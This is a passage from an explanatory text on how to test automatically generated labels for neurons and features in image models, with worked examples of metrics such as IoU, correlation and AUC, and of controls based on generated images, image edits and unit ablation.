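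The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the framework uses Mammo-CLIP to supply the labels. When Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder is the target, the neurons and the concept scores come from the same network and can share the same mistakes. Suppose four of ten mammograms show calcifications, and Mammo-CLIP's "calcification" score is high for these four and for two images with bright skin folds. A neuron in Mammo-CLIP makes the same two mistakes, while a ResNet101 neuron activates on exactly the four correct images:

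| Neuron | Correlation with Mammo-CLIP's score | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mammo-CLIP | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ResNet101 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In this invented example, the better calcification detector gets the lower score. The real ResNet101 may have less interpretable neurons, but a labeller biased towards its own encoder would produce the same result. The two networks also differ in architecture and training data, and the researchers did not measure how well either performed on the probing images. Radiologists' marks would give a fairer comparison for at least some concepts, since VinDr-Mammo, the mammogram collection Salahuddin and colleagues used, records the locations of masses and calcifications.

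## Testing a label before relying on it

Radiologists' marks on scans would be a good test of the label "calcification" because radiologists work independently of the model that supplied the label. Few visual features have annotations like these, so researchers have to test most labels with new photographs, generated pictures or changes to the network itself. These tests support different claims.

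### Predicting activations on new images

An input-based label implies that the unit will activate on images that fit the label and not on others. Oikarinen and colleagues built a general framework around this idea, called NeuronEval, which covers 19 published ways of evaluating labels. Each evaluation needs:

- an activation vector, which lists the unit's activation on every test image
- a concept vector, which lists how well the label fits each of those images, from 0 to 1
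- a metric, which compares the two vectors and returns one score

The concept vector can come from a dataset's annotations, human raters or another model. The test images must differ from those used for labelling, because a label can score well on those images just by fitting their peculiarities. Images from a different collection are better still. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another.

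A unit that activates only on pets illustrates the choice of metric. The six test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label. Precision is the share of fitting images that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do at least one.

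| Label | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because all three images that activate the unit show animals. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo should count against the label, but recall ignores them because they don't activate the unit. "Dog" gets perfect precision because both dogs activate the unit, but precision ignores the cat that also activates it. IoU counts both kinds of error, so it is the only one of the three measures that ranks "pet" above both "animal" and "dog".

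The most common human check of a label measures recall. Researchers show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. The check is quick because nobody has to look at the thousands of other images, but it cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal" when all the images show pets. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that used a metric without this kind of bias.

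### Metrics that detect labels that are too broad or too narrow

To find out which metrics are reliable, Oikarinen and colleagues started from correct labels and damaged them. In the missing-labels test, they randomly changed half the ones in the concept vector to zeros, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they changed random zeros to ones until the number of ones doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good metric should give the damaged label a lower score.

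They required a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if the score dropped this much for over 90 per cent of units in both tests, on real units as well as on simulated units that matched their label perfectly. The real units came from vision and language models and included hidden neurons, class outputs and linear probes. Of 18 metrics, only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), IoU and F1 passed. The table gives the percentage of real units for which the score dropped:

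| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| AUC of the activations | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 99.3 |

IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU).

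AUC and mean activation difference fail because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit activates on exactly 10 of 10,000 images, and these are the only ones that show a volcano. The AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, counting ties as half. For "volcano" it is 1. Now take the label "erupting volcano", which fits only five of the ten images. The other five join 9,990 images that don't activate the unit, so the AUC becomes

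1 − 0.5 × 5/9,995 = 0.99975

The difference between the average activation with and without the concept also barely changes, from 1 to 0.9995, but the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71.

Because random damage may not resemble the mistakes that labelling methods make, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got almost identical results. They stress that passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for instance, changes if a constant is added to every activation. Adding 1 to the pet unit's activations gives (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1). The cosine for "pet" falls from 1 to 0.89 while the cosine for "animal" rises from 0.71 to 0.95, so the wrong label scores higher. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the averages first.

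Another comparison used units whose function was already known, mostly class outputs, to measure how well each metric separated correct labels from incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for AUC, 0.70 for mean activation difference and 0.67 for recall. Correlation is the best default on current evidence, though hidden units may behave differently.

### Testing a label on generated pictures

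Many labels have no annotated photographs to go with them. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, solved this problem with an image generator:

1. Use the label as a prompt and generate a set of pictures.
2. Record the unit's activation on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

Their AUC is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. Their mean activation difference (MAD) is

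MAD = (average on generated pictures − average on control photographs) / s

where s is the standard deviation on the control photographs. If the averages are 3 and 1 and s is 0.5, the MAD is 4.

Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on the class outputs of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. This shows that CoSy can separate a correct label from a random one. The check doesn't cover labels that are nearly right, which labelling methods produce more often than random ones.

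Suppose a unit activates equally on all dogs, and two of 100 control photographs show dogs. Generated pictures of dogs activate the unit more than the other 98 photographs do, so the AUC for "dog" is 0.98. Generated pictures of pugs produce the same activations, so "pug" also gets 0.98.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain that using AUC or MAD here is understandable because the control set may contain unmarked dogs, and these metrics hardly change when some positive labels are missing. For the same reason, the metrics hardly change when the label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated pictures only to estimate precision, and estimating recall from existing photographs. Precision and recall combine into F1, which passes both tests.

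Kopf and colleagues included a self-supervised encoder, DINO ViT-S/8, in their comparison. Labels from CLIP-Dissect had an average AUC of 0.95 on DINO, the same as on a ResNet-50 and well above the 0.78 on a supervised ViT-B/16. INVERT, which chooses among a dataset's own labels by maximising AUC, scored 0.73 on DINO, 0.96 on the ResNet and 0.89 on the ViT. These results don't suggest that DINO's neurons are unusually hard to label, but the comparison used only 50 neurons per encoder, and many of the labels could be too narrow.

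A low score doesn't prove that a label is wrong. MILAN's labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", scored close to chance for most encoders, and Kopf and colleagues suspect this was partly due to the generator's difficulty with abstract prompts. An accurate label for one of DINOv2's texture features could score poorly for the same reason.

Dreyer and colleagues also use generated pictures but score the labels differently. They compute the unit's average activation on the pictures for each candidate label, then rescale the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the averages for three candidates are 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the last candidate gets a perfect score, even though none of them activates the unit much. The rescaled score is therefore useful for choosing among candidates, but it can't show whether the best one is good enough.

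Bouanani and colleagues compared contrastive labelling with older methods using diffusion mean activation, which divides a unit's average activation by its highest activation on the probing set. A weak label therefore gets a low score regardless of the other candidates. But almost any label would score highly for a unit that activates strongly on almost everything, so Bouanani and colleagues also report AUC.

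### When the generator adds the surroundings

Bouanani and colleagues describe a sparse-autoencoder latent whose top images nearly all show a spider on a web. Older methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures generated from those labels activated it only weakly. Pictures generated from "spider web" activated it strongly, and one of its top photographs showed a web without a spider. This test can miss a wrong label if the generated pictures repeat the co-occurrence that caused the error, for example if pictures generated from "spider" also show webs.

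The test worked here, presumably because the generator didn't draw a prominent web around most spiders. Suppose instead that it draws a web in nine out of ten pictures of a spider, and that the latent's activation is 0.8 with a web and 0.1 without one. The average for "spider" is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

compared with 0.80 for "spider web". With the usual variation between pictures, the test could easily favour the wrong label.

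The prompt used to generate test images can make it harder to tell whether a feature responds to an object or its setting. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for the object in its "natural setting". That suits realistic pictures but is a poor choice for separating the two. A researcher who suspects that a feature responds to the web rather than the spider should generate images of a spider on a plain table and of an empty web, check that the images match the prompts, and compare the feature's activations.

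Astolfi and colleagues also measured how well generated pictures can replace photographs. For each of 41 concepts, they built one concept activation vector from photographs and another from pictures by each of three generators, using four classifiers trained on ImageNet. The average cosine similarity between the photograph and generated-picture vectors was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator. Similarity varied widely by concept, with 0.70 to 0.82 for "guitarist" but only 0.33 to 0.49 for "grass".

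The generated pictures were also too uniform. Measured with CLIP, photographs of the same concept had an average similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for generated pictures. A label can therefore score well even if the unit responds only to one standard version of the concept. Using several generators and varied prompts reduces this risk, although different generators may still produce similar versions.

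### High scores in a recent labelling method

Recent papers still rely on AUC and MAD. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose labels for a neuron and an image generator to draw them. The neuron's average activation on the pictures guides the next proposal. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the method selects the label whose pictures produced the highest average activation. LINE needs neither CLIP nor an aligner, so it is well suited to encoders trained without captions.

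Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC and MAD fail the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, and therefore also report a correlation on real photographs. These are averages over 100 neurons:

| Encoder and measure | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, AUC | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| DINOv3, MAD | 2.05 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| DINOv3, correlation | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-50, AUC | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
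| ResNet-50, MAD | 5.28 | 3.56 | 2.81 |
| ResNet-50, correlation | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 |

For DINOv3, a high AUC of 0.94 came with a correlation of only 0.032, which means that the label accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in activation. LINE's high rank shows that its labels fit somewhat better than the alternatives. It does not establish Zaigrajew and colleagues' conclusion that the labels fit the whole range of activations. The ranking also depends on the measure. On two ResNets trained to recognise scenes, Describe-and-Dissect had a lower AUC than LINE but a higher correlation.

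The low correlations depend partly on the model that scores how well a label fits each photograph, so even a good label can have a low correlation. Suppose a perfect label fits one photograph in 1,000, the neuron activates on exactly those photographs, and the model's score is 3 standard deviations higher on them than on the rest. The correlation is only about 0.09, because the score also varies among the other 999. A researcher should therefore run the same test on class outputs with their correct names, to see how high the correlation can realistically get, and on random labels, to see what correlation to expect by chance.

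LINE's high AUC is also partly circular, because LINE and the CoSy evaluation both generated images with Stable Diffusion XL. LINE therefore searched for labels using the same kind of picture later used to test them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, FLUX, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The correlation on real photographs hardly changed. The shared generator therefore explains only part of LINE's lead.

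### A judge that shares the labeller's mistakes

The judge in LINE's correlation test is SigLIP, another CLIP-style model. Bouanani and colleagues also use SigLIP and call the measure the simulation correlation score:

correlation over images x of a(x) and σ(cos(F(x), F(t)))

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, F(x) and F(t) are SigLIP's vectors for the image and the label, and σ converts the cosine to a number between 0 and 1. For ResNet-50, Bouanani and colleagues report average correlations of 0.20 to 0.26, while LINE's figure is 0.081. These figures are not comparable, because the studies used different procedures and Bouanani and colleagues tested the 200 units with the highest average activation.

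Correlation is a good metric, but it can't correct a wrong concept vector. Suppose CLIP labels a DINOv2 unit for muzzles "tail", and SigLIP also confuses the two. SigLIP will then give high "tail" scores to the photographs of faces that activate the unit, and the wrong label will pass the test.

Using a second model catches mistakes peculiar to the first, but is much less likely to catch those that both learned from the way people write captions. The problem is greatest in specialised fields, where alternatives are scarce. For skin lesions, Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable image generator, so they measured faithfulness only by correlation with scores from DermLIP, another image-text model for dermatology.

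Human annotations avoid this circularity, and a sample is often enough. Suppose a unit activates on 500 of 50,000 photographs. Annotators look at 100 of these and find the concept in 90, then look at 400 of the other 49,500 and find it in four. If we simply pool the sample, 90 of the 94 photographs with the concept activate the unit, which suggests a precision of 0.96. But each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

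- Activating photographs with the concept: 0.90 × 500 = 450
- Other photographs with the concept: 0.01 × 49,500 = 495
- Precision: 450 / (450 + 495) = 0.48

The label has a recall of 0.90 but an F1 of 0.62, so it is much too broad. When a test set oversamples images with high activations, failing to correct for this can make a good metric unreliable. When Oikarinen and colleagues took half of the test images from those with the highest activations and made no correction, correlation failed the extra-labels test.

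The estimate of 495 is based on only four photographs, so it is very uncertain. Finding four in 400 is consistent with a true share of roughly 0.3 to 2.5 per cent, so the precision could be between about 0.26 and 0.77. The annotators should therefore spend most of their remaining time on photographs that do not activate the unit.

### Controls for an aligner

Mapping a feature into CLIP's space adds another source of error, because cosine similarity can be high even when the translated direction is mostly noise. In a comparison with the classifier's own class vectors, translated labels matched fewer than a fifth of the class names for DeiT. An encoder without classes can't be checked this way. The controls proposed below need neither classes nor captions.

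One check is to replace the target model with an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but random weights. The researcher fits a new aligner to the copy, labels its units from the same concept bank, and runs the test on new photographs for both networks' labels. If the trained encoder's labels have an average correlation of 0.20 and the untrained one's 0.15, most of the score doesn't depend on anything the encoder learned. The untrained score will rarely be zero, because even random weights pass on some information about colour and brightness.

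Shuffling the image pairs tests whether a label's similarity is higher than chance. The researcher matches each photograph's vector in the target model with CLIP's vector for a different photograph, then fits the aligner as usual. The paired images are now unrelated, so any word the map gives a unit comes from random error. If a unit's label has a similarity of 0.31, and the best words from 100 shuffled maps usually score between 0.25 and 0.35, the label is no better than chance.

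A label can outscore all the shuffled maps and still be wrong. For example, the invented unit for curly texture correlated with CLIP's "dog" value. Shuffling destroys that relationship too, so "dog" would look significant.

Refitting the map on different images can expose this error if the images are well chosen. Two random halves of ImageNet will both contain curly-coated dogs, so the maps fitted on them will both label the texture "dog". A better test adds photographs of curly rugs and smooth-coated dogs until the texture is equally common in images with and without dogs. The texture and dogs are then uncorrelated, so the fit no longer favours mapping the texture to "dog".

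As a further check, the researcher can repeat the whole procedure with a second CLIP-style model and compare the two labels for each unit. If they disagree, that is a good reason to reject the label, or at least to replace it with a broader one that covers both. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct, especially if both models learned from similar web captions. For example, if neither model represents curly texture, both may label a unit that responds to it "dog".

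### Changing the image

If a label is correct, removing the object it names from an image should also lower the neuron's activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues had an image-editing model delete the named object while keeping the rest of the photograph. In a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the neuron with that label to almost zero.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the background stays largely the same. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or introduced visible errors, and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that a test may then fail because of a bad edit rather than a wrong label. A useful control would be to remove another object of similar size with the same editor. If the activation falls just as much, the neuron may be responding to damage in the image.

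Astolfi and colleagues used similar edits to test concept activation vectors. They removed a concept from photographs of a class and measured how much the concept's estimated contribution to the class score fell. The average fall was 0.031 for vectors built from photographs and 0.013 to 0.016 for those built from generated pictures. This weaker response to the concept's removal is another reason to prefer photographs where they exist.

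They also found that the contribution fell more when the classifier's probability for the class fell more, with a rank correlation of 0.66. They interpret this as evidence that the edits succeeded. This evidence is fairly weak, because an edit can destroy the object along with the concept. For example, removing "sphere" from a photograph of a golf ball leaves little for a classifier to recognise as a golf ball.

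### Changing the unit

Editing a photograph shows what the unit responds to, but testing a claim about the model's decisions also requires changing the unit's activation while keeping the rest of its layer fixed.

Suppose a linear classifier attached to DINOv2 uses a unit labelled "stripes". On a photograph of a zebra, the unit's activation is 3, and its weight is 0.8 for "zebra" and −0.1 for "horse". Setting the activation to 0 lowers the zebra score by 2.4 and raises the horse score by 0.3. Doubling the activation has the opposite effect. These changes show that the unit influences the decision, but they don't show that "stripes" is the right label, because they would be the same if the unit responded to savannah grass.

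To test the name and the influence together, a researcher can edit the photograph and then undo the edit's effect on the unit alone:

1. Record the original scores. Suppose the zebra score is 5.
2. Edit the stripes out of the photograph. The score falls to 2, and the unit's activation falls from 3 to 0.5.
3. Keep the edited photograph but set the unit back to 3. The score rises by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, to 4.

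The unit therefore accounts for two thirds of the effect of removing the stripes. If it responded to grass instead, its activation would stay at 3 in the second step, and the third step would change nothing.

A feature may be important even if changing its unit has little effect, because other units may carry the same information, as they seem to in DeiT and DINO. Removing a group of units with similar labels can reveal this. The researcher should compare a large effect with the effect of changing randomly chosen units by the same amount, since any big change to a network may lower its accuracy. The researcher should also write down beforehand which outputs will rise or fall if the label is correct.

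The value that replaces the activation also matters. If a neuron is normally active, setting it to zero can put the network in a state it never encountered in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. The neuron's average activation over many images is usually a safer replacement. Zero is normal for a sparse-autoencoder latent, which is inactive on most images, but doubling a strong activation may produce an unusual value.

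### Matching the check to the use

How much testing a label needs depends on how it will be used. The test images should always be ones that were not used to choose the label.

| Intended use | Check |
|---|---|
| Finding units that deserve a closer look | Compare the label with the unit's top images and with similar images that hardly activate it |
| Stating what activates a unit | Measure correlation or F1 on new photographs, with human annotations that include a random sample |
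| Naming a direction through an aligner | Do the same, and also shuffle the pairs and refit the map on images that separate features that usually occur together |
| Comparing labelling methods | Use the same units and images for all methods, and a generator and judge that none of them used |
| Showing concept scores to users of a concept bottleneck model | Compare each score with human annotations, and replace the concepts with unrelated phrases to see whether accuracy falls |
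| Explaining a decision | Edit the feature out of the image, restore the unit's activation and compare the effect with that of random units |
| Removing an unwanted feature | Ablate the units, then measure accuracy both where the feature misleads the model and where it helps, with random ablations for comparison |
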